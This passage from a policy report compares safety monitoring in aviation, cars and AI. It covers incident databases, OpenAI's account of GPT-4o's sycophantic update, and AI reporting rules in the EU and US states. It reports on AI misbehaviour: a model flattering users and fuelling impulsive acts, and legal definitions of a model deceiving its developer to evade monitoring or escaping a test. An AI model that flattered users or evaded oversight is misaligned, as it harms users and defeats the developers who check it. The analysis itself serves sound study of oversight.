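Werfelman (2024) points out in *Steady Improvement* that the risk has fallen by about half every ten years. In the US it fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, considerably more than that trend, so something probably helped beyond the usual progress. The figures don't show whether it was shared data, better aircraft or something else.

The result also depends on which years are compared, because a single crash can kill hundreds of people. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* lists 380 deaths in 1996, 1 in 1998, 531 in 2001 and none in 2002. There were 3 deaths in 2008, so comparing only 1998 with 2008 would show that deaths tripled. Five-year totals, which are more informative, fell by 89%, from 796 deaths in 1994–1998 to 90 in 2004–2008.

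Measures of safety can also move in different directions. In *Pilot error in air carrier mishaps*, Baker, Qiang and colleagues (2008) examined 558 US airline mishaps from 1983 to 2002. The share that involved pilot error fell from 42% to 25%, which suggests that efforts to reduce such errors were working. But the overall rate of mishaps stayed about the same, so mishaps without pilot error must have become more common.

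The evidence is clearer for some individual changes. Planes carry a system that warns pilots when they are flying too close to the ground. Voluntary reports showed that it sometimes gave false alarms and that pilots were starting to ignore it. The FAA and the airlines used shared data to find out what was causing the false alarms and made two changes, after which fewer were reported. Monitoring found a problem nobody had predicted and the fix worked, though this doesn't show how many lives the changes saved.

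How much safety investigations help may also depend on how well the rest of the system works. Stein and colleagues cite research finding that transport safety boards sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. This may be because a good recommendation achieves little if the regulator or the airlines can't afford to follow it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia. A faulty sensor had indicated that the plane's nose was too high, so software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed it down. Within days, the FAA knew that MCAS had played a part. On November 7 it ordered airlines to tell pilots how to recover from such a dive, but FlightGlobal reports that the order did not mention MCAS.

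The FAA then estimated the risk of leaving MCAS unfixed. It expected more than 15 further fatal crashes over the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 planes, killing over 2,900 people, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff in 2020. The FAA completed this analysis on December 3, five weeks after the crash, and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

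A rough calculation shows why this may have looked reasonable. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 planes over 30 years is one crash for every 9,600 years that a single plane is in service. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019. If about 350 planes flew until then, the chance of another crash would be about 2%. That is very high for an airliner, but it might have seemed tolerable to officials who thought the new instructions to pilots would be enough.

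But the estimate assumed that only 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If the true figure had been 1 in 10, the chance of a crash before July would have been about 20%. Boeing had reason to doubt the FAA's assumption. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a similar failure in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic."

Boeing delivered nearly 150 more 737 MAX planes after the first crash. In February 2019 the FAA's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, met two senior members of Congress, and the FAA described the crash to them as a "one-off." On March 10, less than a month later, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the plane on March 13, after China and the European Union had done so.

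Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA later that year, told the House Transportation Committee that the agency had not known the root cause of the first crash when it made its estimate. The committee rejected this defense because his own written answers showed that the FAA had known about both the sensor and MCAS. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its analysis had agreed with the FAA's and that both had followed the established process. If that is true, it reflects poorly on the process. The committee never found out which of the FAA's senior leaders knew about the estimate. Bahrami said he was not familiar with the estimate's details.

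Monitoring had therefore identified the danger more than three months before the second crash. The FAA had the power to ground the plane at once, without a new law. It failed to act because it relied on a doubtful assumption about pilots, and perhaps also because the people with the most authority did not study the warning.

The case also exposed a legal gap. In early 2019 the FAA reviewed how Boeing had developed MCAS and found no violation of its regulations. Congress tightened the rules on certifying aircraft in December 2020, 26 months after the first crash. An expert panel later recommended 13 improvements to how the FAA assesses such risks, but The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* notes that the agency refused to discuss its 2018 estimate with the panel.

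### Thousands of near misses in Washington

The FAA also failed to act on near misses before a collision near Washington's Reagan airport. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter hit an airliner that was about to land, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft.

Investigators found thousands of earlier cases of planes and helicopters coming too close together near the airport, according to Claims Journal's *'Systemic' Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026). After a near miss in the same place in 2013, a working group had advised the FAA to move or remove the helicopter route, but the agency did neither. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* adds that air traffic controllers and helicopter operators had also raised concerns. The Army had no program to monitor flight data from helicopters near major airports.

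The NTSB named the FAA's choice of helicopter route, and its failure to review the available data and act on recommendations, as part of the probable cause. A regulator might be reluctant to make such a finding about itself. But the board can't force anyone to respond. It made 50 recommendations in January 2026, and six months later, in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (2026), its chair drew attention to the ones that remained open.

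### General Motors and the ignition switch

US car regulation is closer to the incremental approach to AI. Manufacturers certify that a new model meets federal safety standards and can sell it without first getting government approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) then looks for defects and can order a recall.

In the 2000s, General Motors (GM) sold millions of cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position while someone was driving. This shut down the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled 8.7 million in the US. By June 2015, its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths.

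NHTSA had received signs of the defect as early as 2003, about 11 years before the recall. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, traced how the agency handled them. In June 2007, GM gave NHTSA a state trooper's report on a fatal crash that named the switch as a possible reason the air bags had not inflated. Two employees read the report, but neither noted the connection. In November 2007, NHTSA considered investigating the air bags but decided not to, and did not record why. A senior official asked for more information, but the employee monitoring the issue left in 2008 and nobody took over the work.

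These were partly individual mistakes, but the audit also found weaknesses that would have made any defect hard to spot:

- **Too many complaints.** NHTSA received about 330 complaints a day and set aside about 90% of them after an initial screening. Half of the screeners said they did not consistently look for similar complaints.
- **Vague categories.** Manufacturers had to sort problems into 24 categories, although a typical car has more than 15,000 components. A faulty air bag part inside a seat could count as a problem with the air bags, the seats or the electrical system.
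- **No statistical baseline.** NHTSA did not work out what the data would look like if there were no defects, so it could not tell a real trend from chance. Drug regulators have methods for this, such as the proportional reporting ratio.
- **No checks on companies.** NHTSA had never used its power to inspect manufacturers' records and relied on what one official called the "honor system." Some companies wrote "strange odor" in their reports to avoid the word "fire." Another left out about 1,700 claims of death and injury.

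GM also knew more than it told NHTSA, and in May 2014 it paid a $35 million civil penalty for reporting the defect late. So the duty to report did not make GM report on time, and better reports might not have helped an office that overlooked the ones it had. The audit made 17 recommendations. More than a year later, the chair of the Senate committee that oversees NHTSA asked the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) for the status of each one.

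### Crash reports for self-driving cars

In June 2021, NHTSA issued a Standing General Order requiring companies that make or operate automated vehicles to report certain crashes. The agency did not need a new law, because an existing statute already let it demand reports from companies. Supporters of the incremental approach could fairly cite this as a success, since the agency collected evidence about this form of AI while it was still at an early stage.

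The order covers two types of system. *Automated driving systems* do all of the driving, at least in some places and conditions, as robotaxis do. *Level 2* systems steer and control the car's speed, but the driver has to pay attention throughout. The company must report a crash only if the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before it. After NHTSA's 2025 amendment, the main thresholds are:

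| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an air bag inflating, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Other crashes with property damage above $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
| Smaller damage | Monthly report if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | No report |
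| Near miss | No report | No report |

The amendment made reporting much less work. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on about 9,600 reports and updates, down from 31,319 hours under the earlier rules. The new total averages about 175 hours per company, which is little for a carmaker.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* shows that the data have serious flaws. Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far the vehicles travel, so crash reports alone, like reports about drugs, can't show which product is more dangerous.

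Cars that record and transmit more data can also make their manufacturer look worse. One company may learn about a crash within minutes, while another may learn about a similar crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. Under earlier versions of the order, several companies could report the same crash, and some companies confused the two types of system.

NHTSA has decided to accept most of these problems. In its May 2026 notice, the agency describes the order as an early warning system that was never meant to produce a scorecard. It can ask for mileage when it investigates a company. The agency says the reports on Level 2 systems have informed many investigations. It rejected requests to require near-miss reports because of the extra work, and requests to require independent verification because this would delay the reports.

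The order is still temporary. Mondaq's *NHTSA To Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements For Automated Driving* reported that the order was due to expire in April 2026 and that NHTSA intended to replace it with a permanent rule. In May 2026 the agency was still planning that rule, and asked the White House budget office to approve three more years of reporting in the meantime.

### Cruise and Waymo

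On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging, which was the most important evidence of a fault in its software.

NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million for its incomplete reports. Cruise also paid a California regulator $112,500, and it paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. These were small amounts for a company that had cost GM billions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles did more damage when it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks after the crash. Cruise then stopped its driverless cars across the country, and GM stopped funding Cruise's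 robotaxi business in December 2024.

The department could act so quickly because California requires a permit before a company can operate driverless cars. The most effective response to Cruise's misconduct therefore depended on a rule that applied before deployment. The case also shows the benefit of having several regulators, since the department said it learned about the dragging from another agency, not from Cruise.

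Another weakness is that the Standing General Order did not require companies to report traffic violations that caused no crash. In the autumn of 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded cars from Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, illegally passing buses that had stopped for children. There were about 20 such violations by early December, but the cars hit nobody. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after news coverage of a similar event in Atlanta. In December, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles.

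Waymo could update its cars remotely, which is much faster than asking owners to bring them to a dealer. But the Austin school district reported more violations after Waymo had changed the software, and the NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026. That month a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation within about a week. The Austin violations were discovered because the buses happened to carry cameras. These cases suggest that the US system responds quickly to a crash but depends on luck to discover a near miss. NHTSA already had the Austin example when it declined to require near-miss reports.

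### Which of these features does AI share?

An independent investigator was valuable in Washington because the FAA was partly responsible for the collision. An AI regulator could also be at fault, for example if it had ignored complaints about a chatbot. The US has no equivalent of the NTSB for AI in general, although CSET's Dixon and Frase have proposed one. Investigators might be able to replay an AI system's conversations or actions from its logs, which would be more useful than examining wreckage. But the company usually controls the logs, and it may have changed the model since the incident.

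Protected reporting would be harder to copy. A pilot who reports to NASA is protected from losing a license and also has a personal interest in safer flights. Most AI engineers have no license to lose and are more likely to fear losing their jobs, while their employers fear lawsuits, so a similar program for AI would need to offer different protections. It would also have to deny protection to a company that knowingly took a risk, just as the FAA's waiver excludes deliberate violations.

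The number of accidents also affects whether regulators can investigate them all. US airlines had between 18 and 36 accidents a year from 1990 to 1995, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, few enough to investigate every one. NHTSA expects more than 9,000 reports of crashes involving automated vehicles each year and has to choose which to pursue. General-purpose AI systems have far more users than robotaxis do, and many of their failures leave no visible damage. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues suggest making reports mandatory only for a narrow set of severe incidents at first, with voluntary reports for the rest. This would give an investigator a manageable number of cases, but reporting a biased hiring tool would probably be voluntary, and nobody might do it.

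Finally, transport regulators can take a dangerous product out of use. The FAA can ground an aircraft and NHTSA can order a recall, though they sometimes wait too long. Recalling an AI model would be easy if it ran only on the company's servers. But if the company has published the model for anyone to download, a recall can't remove the copies people already have, and the regulator may not know who is using them.

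## What do AI incident records capture, and what do they miss?

The FDA receives more than two million reports about drugs each year, and the FAA can study flight data from almost every US airline. For most AI systems, the nearest equivalent is a few public databases that people or software compile mainly from news stories. These databases are much better at documenting deepfake scams and robotaxi crashes than unfair job rejections, and nobody can use them to calculate how often AI does harm.

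### How the databases find cases

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls starting the AI Incident Database (AIID) in 2018 because AI companies were repeating one another's mistakes and had no shared record to learn from. Anyone can submit a news story, court filing or other document, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires editors to identify a specific event, an AI system that helped to cause it, and a harm or near harm, with at least one supporting source, before recording an incident. A system helped to cause the event if the harm would probably not have happened without it. A near harm qualifies only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts, but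 one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually doesn't. Editors record what their sources allege without judging whether it is true.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database (AIID) recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The annual number had stayed below 100 until 2022. The editors have since added entries faster. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists 148 new entries from May to July 2026, compared with 108 in the roundup for November 2025 to January 2026. Not all of these entries are for new events, and the latest batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021.

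The OECD uses software instead, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A commercial service scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models also classify each article, and if most articles about an event get a different label from the event itself, the event takes the articles' label.

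The monthly total of incidents in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reached 435 in January 2026. The six-month average was 326, a pace of about 3,900 a year, which is more than ten times the AI Incident Database's total for 2025. By November 2026, the OECD monitor held about 18,935 incidents and hazards.

Some of the monitor's entries stretch its definitions. It lists the airline Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs as an incident because AI was one reason for the cuts, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data center components as a hazard. The AIID's editors would probably reject the Microsoft story because it describes no event in which an AI system nearly hurt anyone. The monitor's software also stops adding articles to an event after four days and may treat later coverage as a separate event, so a long-running story could count more than once.

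A third database, the AIAAIC Repository, works more like the AIID. It takes submissions from the public, filters them and publishes the results, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. The repository's full name refers to "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies," so it also covers simpler software and public disputes.

### What a rising count means

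The AIID's total rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. As with any raw count, changes in use, in recording and in harm per use could all have contributed, and several combinations would produce the same increase:

| Change in use | Change in the share of harms recorded | Implied change in harm per use |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Up 55% |
| Up 20% | Up 30% | Almost none |
| Doubled | None | Down 22% |
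| Doubled | Up 50% | Down 48% |

Use of AI certainly grew in 2025, so the first row is wrong, but the database can't show which of the others is closest to the truth. The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more media attention. That doesn't show which row is closest either, because news about investment and new products may have grown faster than news about harm.

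The editors' choices also affect the count. At least 15 of the AIID's 148 new entries from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of fake videos around an election there and searched back through the local news. This search preserved cases that the international press had mostly ignored, but the number of entries doesn't show whether Kosovo has more AI incidents than its neighbors. Similarly, the OECD changed its classification method in November 2024 and has been relabeling older cases since, so comparisons across that date need care.

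A rate would also require a measure of use. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), McGregor says customers trust aviation partly because the government knows how safe flying is per mile. AI has no obvious equivalent of a mile. An agent that works all day has many more chances to do damage than a chatbot asked for one recipe, so dividing incidents by the number of users would be misleading for some harms and reasonable for others.

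Even a perfect count of incidents would not measure the total harm, because each incident counts once however many people it affects. In one AIID entry, scammers sought money from a Florida couple with a fake image of their missing puppy. In another, the chat platform Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake.

### Harms that leave no record

Of the 148 entries from May to July 2026, 27 concern scams and impersonation, 25 concern political manipulation, and only five concern employment, pricing and similar economic harms. One of those five is an allegation that the software company Eightfold secretly scored job applicants for employers. The counts are not a reliable measure of how common AI scams are relative to unfair decisions about jobs and prices, because a scam victim eventually notices that the money is gone, while a rejected applicant may never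 learn that software was involved.

Sometimes no one could identify the victims even with all the records. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 12% of qualified women. If a million qualified women apply, the higher rate means 20,000 extra rejections, but nobody can tell which 20,000 women would otherwise have passed. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, a study that found this pattern without identifying particular events would count as an "issue," not an incident. This rule suits a catalog of events, but it excludes what may be the best evidence of discrimination.

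Physical damage is also easier to record than other kinds of harm. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* notes that data on tangible harm are more consistent and easier to analyze because people can observe such harm directly. A robotaxi crash happens at a specific time and place, but a person who becomes dependent on a chatbot over a year may not be able to say when the harm began.

Researchers can find some of these slower effects by looking for them. Stanford HAI describes a study of more than 35,000 conversation excerpts that users of Replika, an AI companion app, had shared in an online community. The researchers identified six kinds of harm, including verbal abuse, self-harm and violations of privacy. This is a small example of active surveillance, though people who share their conversations online may not be typical users.

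Stein and colleagues point out that anyone with suitable hardware can run a downloadable model privately, which leaves no company with a record of what people do with it. Someone who finds a sexual deepfake of herself may have no way to discover which model produced it, and the AIID's editors can then name only a general category of developer. As a result, a downloadable model may be named in far fewer entries than a well-known chatbot that causes the same amount of harm.

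Many failures also stay inside the organizations where they happen. In a survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organizations reported AI incidents in 2025, the same share as in 2024, but among those organizations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Few of these incidents probably reached a newspaper. The survey will also have missed incidents that leaders did not know about or did not want to admit.

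Finally, the databases rely on press coverage and share its biases. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language stories to be overrepresented. They warn that a lack of entries for a country or industry is not evidence that it has had no incidents. This is a serious limitation for a government that waits for proof of a gap before it legislates, because the harms least likely to appear in the databases include those whose victims already struggle to get a remedy.

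### How quickly OpenAI found a fault in GPT-4o

A developer that runs its own model can see far more than any public database records. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. OpenAI said the update also fueled users' anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

In a May 2 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained how the update had passed its checks. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The standard tests gave good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery before release and went ahead.

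The update reached all users by Friday, April 25. People soon began posting examples of the model's absurd praise, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The episode lasted less than a week, whereas the FDA typically takes years to add a major warning to a drug.

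This fault was unusually easy to find because it appeared suddenly, anyone could see it in a single conversation, and users remembered how the model had behaved a few days earlier. If the model had become more flattering over a year, they might not have noticed. The trial also shows that data on use can mislead. OpenAI had evidence from real users before the release, but that evidence measured whether they liked the answers, not whether the answers were good for them.

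Incidents reach the public record much more slowly. Between May and July 2026, the AIID added an allegation that GPT-4o had reinforced a California man's delusions before a suicide attempt. The entry dates the incident to March 2025, a month before the faulty update and more than a year before the entry appeared.

### How many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis?

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The company gave percentages, but it also said at about that time that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. Together these give approximate numbers of people:

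| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups may overlap, so adding them together could count some people twice. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. With so many users, some would be in crisis whatever the chatbot did, and it may have helped some of them. To learn what effect ChatGPT had, OpenAI would need to know what happened to people afterward, or compare similar users who had talked to different versions of the model.

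Still, the estimates suggest how much an incident database could miss. If ChatGPT made things worse for 1 in 10,000 of the people who showed signs of suicidal planning, that would be 120 people a week. From May to July 2026, the AIID added 11 entries about chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar dangers. Those entries covered all companies and included incidents from several earlier years.

The estimates are also sensitive to small errors. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged 1 in every 2,000 users who had no sign of psychosis or mania, it would produce about 400,000 false alarms, and only 160,000 of the 560,000 people would have shown such signs. OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the results significantly.

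### Who controls the data on use?

OpenAI decided what to count, how to define it and when to publish the results. Its estimate for suicidal planning covers only explicit signs, so a definition that included hints would give a higher number. Outside researchers would need access to the conversations to repeat the count with a different definition.

Stanford HAI reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. The major gaps in disclosure included the effects of models after release. Some of this secrecy has a commercial motive. Stein and colleagues note that figures on which industries or regions use a model could show competitors where to look for customers. But they warn that complete confidentiality can create conflicts between commercial interests and public safety.

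Users' privacy is a better reason for caution, since people may tell a chatbot things they would not tell their families. Stein and colleagues suggest asking users to donate their conversations or analyzing the data in ways that protect people's identities. Donations would probably be a poor way to study suicidal users, because those in the worst trouble may be the least willing to share. A regulator that wanted only a rate could ask for the number of users with a warning sign and the total number of users. But an independent auditor would have to read at least a sample of conversations to check the company's definition of a warning sign.

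Fear of lawsuits discourages companies from reporting incidents and also affects their internal records. McGregor observes that many companies collect complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents. He advises them to have their lawyers turn incidents into new engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make products safer, but regulators and the public would learn nothing new.

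### Proposals for better data

Stein and colleagues want governments to link incident reports to usage data. They suggest asking companies how much their AI systems are used, in which industries and regions, for what purposes, and how often the systems use tools such as web browsers. If complaints about résumé screening doubled while the number of résumés that AI screened tripled, the regulator could work out that complaints per résumé had fallen by a third. It still could not tell whether the screening was fair, because most applicants would not know when they had reason to complain.

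Gailmard and colleagues propose building on existing systems for reporting harm. AI failures in medical devices would be reported to the FDA, for example, and those in aviation to NASA's confidential reporting program. They argue that the reports would help show whether agencies already have the powers they need or whether Congress should add new ones. The incremental approach depends on answering that question. The reports might also suggest that a feared harm is rarer than expected, but other evidence would have to support that conclusion, since even doctors fail to report most drug reactions.

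Wei and Heim, who wrote *Designing Incident Reporting Systems*, break the design of a reporting system into seven choices:

- whether its purpose is to learn from failures or to hold someone accountable;
- who sends and receives the reports;
- whether it covers safety, rights or security;
- whether it includes hazards and near misses or only actual harm;
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory;
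- who may know the reporter's identity; and
- what the recipient does with the report.

The purpose of an incident reporting system affects most of its other design choices. People speak more freely to an organization that can't punish them, as pilots do when they report to NASA, so Wei and Heim suggest that a government that wants both to learn from incidents and to hold people accountable may need separate systems.

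They also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people. They cite a study estimating that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA. Most reports came through one main system, but air traffic employees supplied 7% of the total and added details to another 7%. Similarly, the developer, the business that bought the system, the user or the person affected may know about an AI failure. Extra channels would help most when at least one of them can recognize the failure. Unlike a bird strike, which often leaves a mark on the plane, a biased score gives an applicant no visible sign of the problem.

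Outside researchers can find some problems before anyone gets hurt. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, legal protection for researchers who test them in good faith, and a way to send each report to every developer it may concern. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, so a report to a single company may leave other companies' models exposed. These reports would describe weaknesses but would not show how often they harm people.

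In the US, The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, has proposed a national incident database. Caroline Jeanmarie, who directs its work on US policy, told Bloomberg Government that reporting should be mandatory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials, but could be voluntary for near misses and lesser failures. Adam Thierer, the policy analyst who opposed a broad AI bill in Virginia, doubted that sweeping requirements would produce much useful information. He also warned that reports could expose companies to lawsuits, and preferred to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities.

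Jeanmarie replied that good reporting would reduce the risk of litigation, because a company that took part, learned from other companies' failures and improved its product would have written proof that it had acted reasonably. This is persuasive for a company that fixes what it finds. But a company that reported a danger and then ignored it would have created evidence against itself, so Thierer is right that some companies would resist. Thierer's worry about useless information also fits NHTSA's experience with complaints about cars, most of which its staff set aside. Still, Jeanmarie and Thierer are fairly close on what to make mandatory, since both would concentrate on the most serious events.

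McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, because they already know how to collect such data and companies object less. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would begin with common definitions and voluntary reporting. Such a system may be the easiest to create, but at first it would do little for rejected job applicants or people harmed by chatbots.

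## What must AI companies report, and to whom?

Public databases mostly contain what journalists notice, so a government that wants better evidence can order companies to report what they know. In early December 2026, Europe and the US had two such duties in force for the most capable AI models, one from the European Union and one from California. New York and Illinois will add theirs on January 1, 2027. All four focus on severe harm, and an AI agent could break into a stranger's database without clearly triggering any of them.

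### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and another for powerful general-purpose models.

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system (usually the company that developed it) to write a monitoring plan before sale and follow it afterward. The plan for a hiring tool might commit the company to comparing how often the tool rejects men and women at each employer. The company can get this data from its customers, but the monitoring duty does not cover sensitive operational data from police forces.

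If monitoring reveals a "serious incident," Article 73 requires the provider to report it. DLA Piper (2025) quotes most of the definition in Article 3(49), which covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights; or
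- serious harm to property or the environment.

The item on fundamental rights makes this definition much wider than anything in the American state laws. For example, a hiring tool that illegally rejected women could cause a serious incident without injuring anyone.

Much of the wording is vague, and DLA Piper reports that companies have criticized it for this. The European Commission published draft guidance in 2025 to clarify it. Under the draft, whether property damage is serious would depend partly on how significant the property was and whether the damage was permanent (Taylor Wessing, 2025). For environmental damage, the guidance refers to existing directives that presume irreversible or long-lasting damage.

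The provider reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. It normally has 15 days, but only 10 after a death and 2 after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. This period starts once the provider knows about the incident and has found a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. This works well for a sudden failure. But if a diagnostic tool slowly becomes less accurate, the provider could take months to establish the link, and the deadline would do little to speed up the report.

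A first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Before informing the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This restriction matters more for AI than for most products because a company can replace a faulty model within hours. The fine for failing to report can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins.

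However, these duties do not yet apply to anyone. The EU postponed its high-risk rules through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The start date for uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the date for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as machinery, moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. If a company discovered this month that its hiring tool had illegally rejected thousands of women, Article 73 would not yet require it to tell a regulator.

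### General-purpose models in the European Union

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the postponement did not affect the duties on general-purpose models. These have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines for breaking them.

Article 55 covers models with "systemic risk." The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Providers must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a template for the reports and said that submitting a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure companies a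 little, but they can still be sued over the incident.

Article 55 sets no deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice does. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the code's deadlines as five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The code also gives companies ten days after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the same as Article 73. Companies that have not signed the code must still obey Article 55, but they can dispute what "undue delay" means.

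It is less clear what happens when a model misbehaves but harms nobody. TNW argues that there is no obvious reporting deadline in this case, since all the listed deadlines depend on a concrete consequence. Another problem is that the duties in Article 55 begin only when a company places a model on the market, while the most capable models are often still in testing.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development before release. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how the Act applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in at Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

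### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first of these laws to require independent safety audits.

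The three laws share their main definitions. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident," which means one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
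- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury; or
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Catastrophic risk covers only cases where the model contributes materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

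These definitions exclude many harms that people already worry about. Suppose a chatbot encouraged 60 users to harm themselves in a year. The developer would probably have nothing to report, because each case would be a separate incident and the chatbot would probably not have escaped anyone's control. A developer would also not have to report the theft of a very dangerous model's weights if nobody had been hurt yet. Oddly, in the text of SB 53 on AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) page, the whistleblower section covers a theft of weights that damages property, but the reporting section does not.

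California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Illinois has the same 72-hour rule. The different starting points may matter as much as the number of days, because a company in California could argue that it hadn't "discovered" a critical safety incident until its lawyers had decided that the event qualified. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require developers to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

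The ordinary reports go to different places:

- In California, they go to the Office of Emergency Services.
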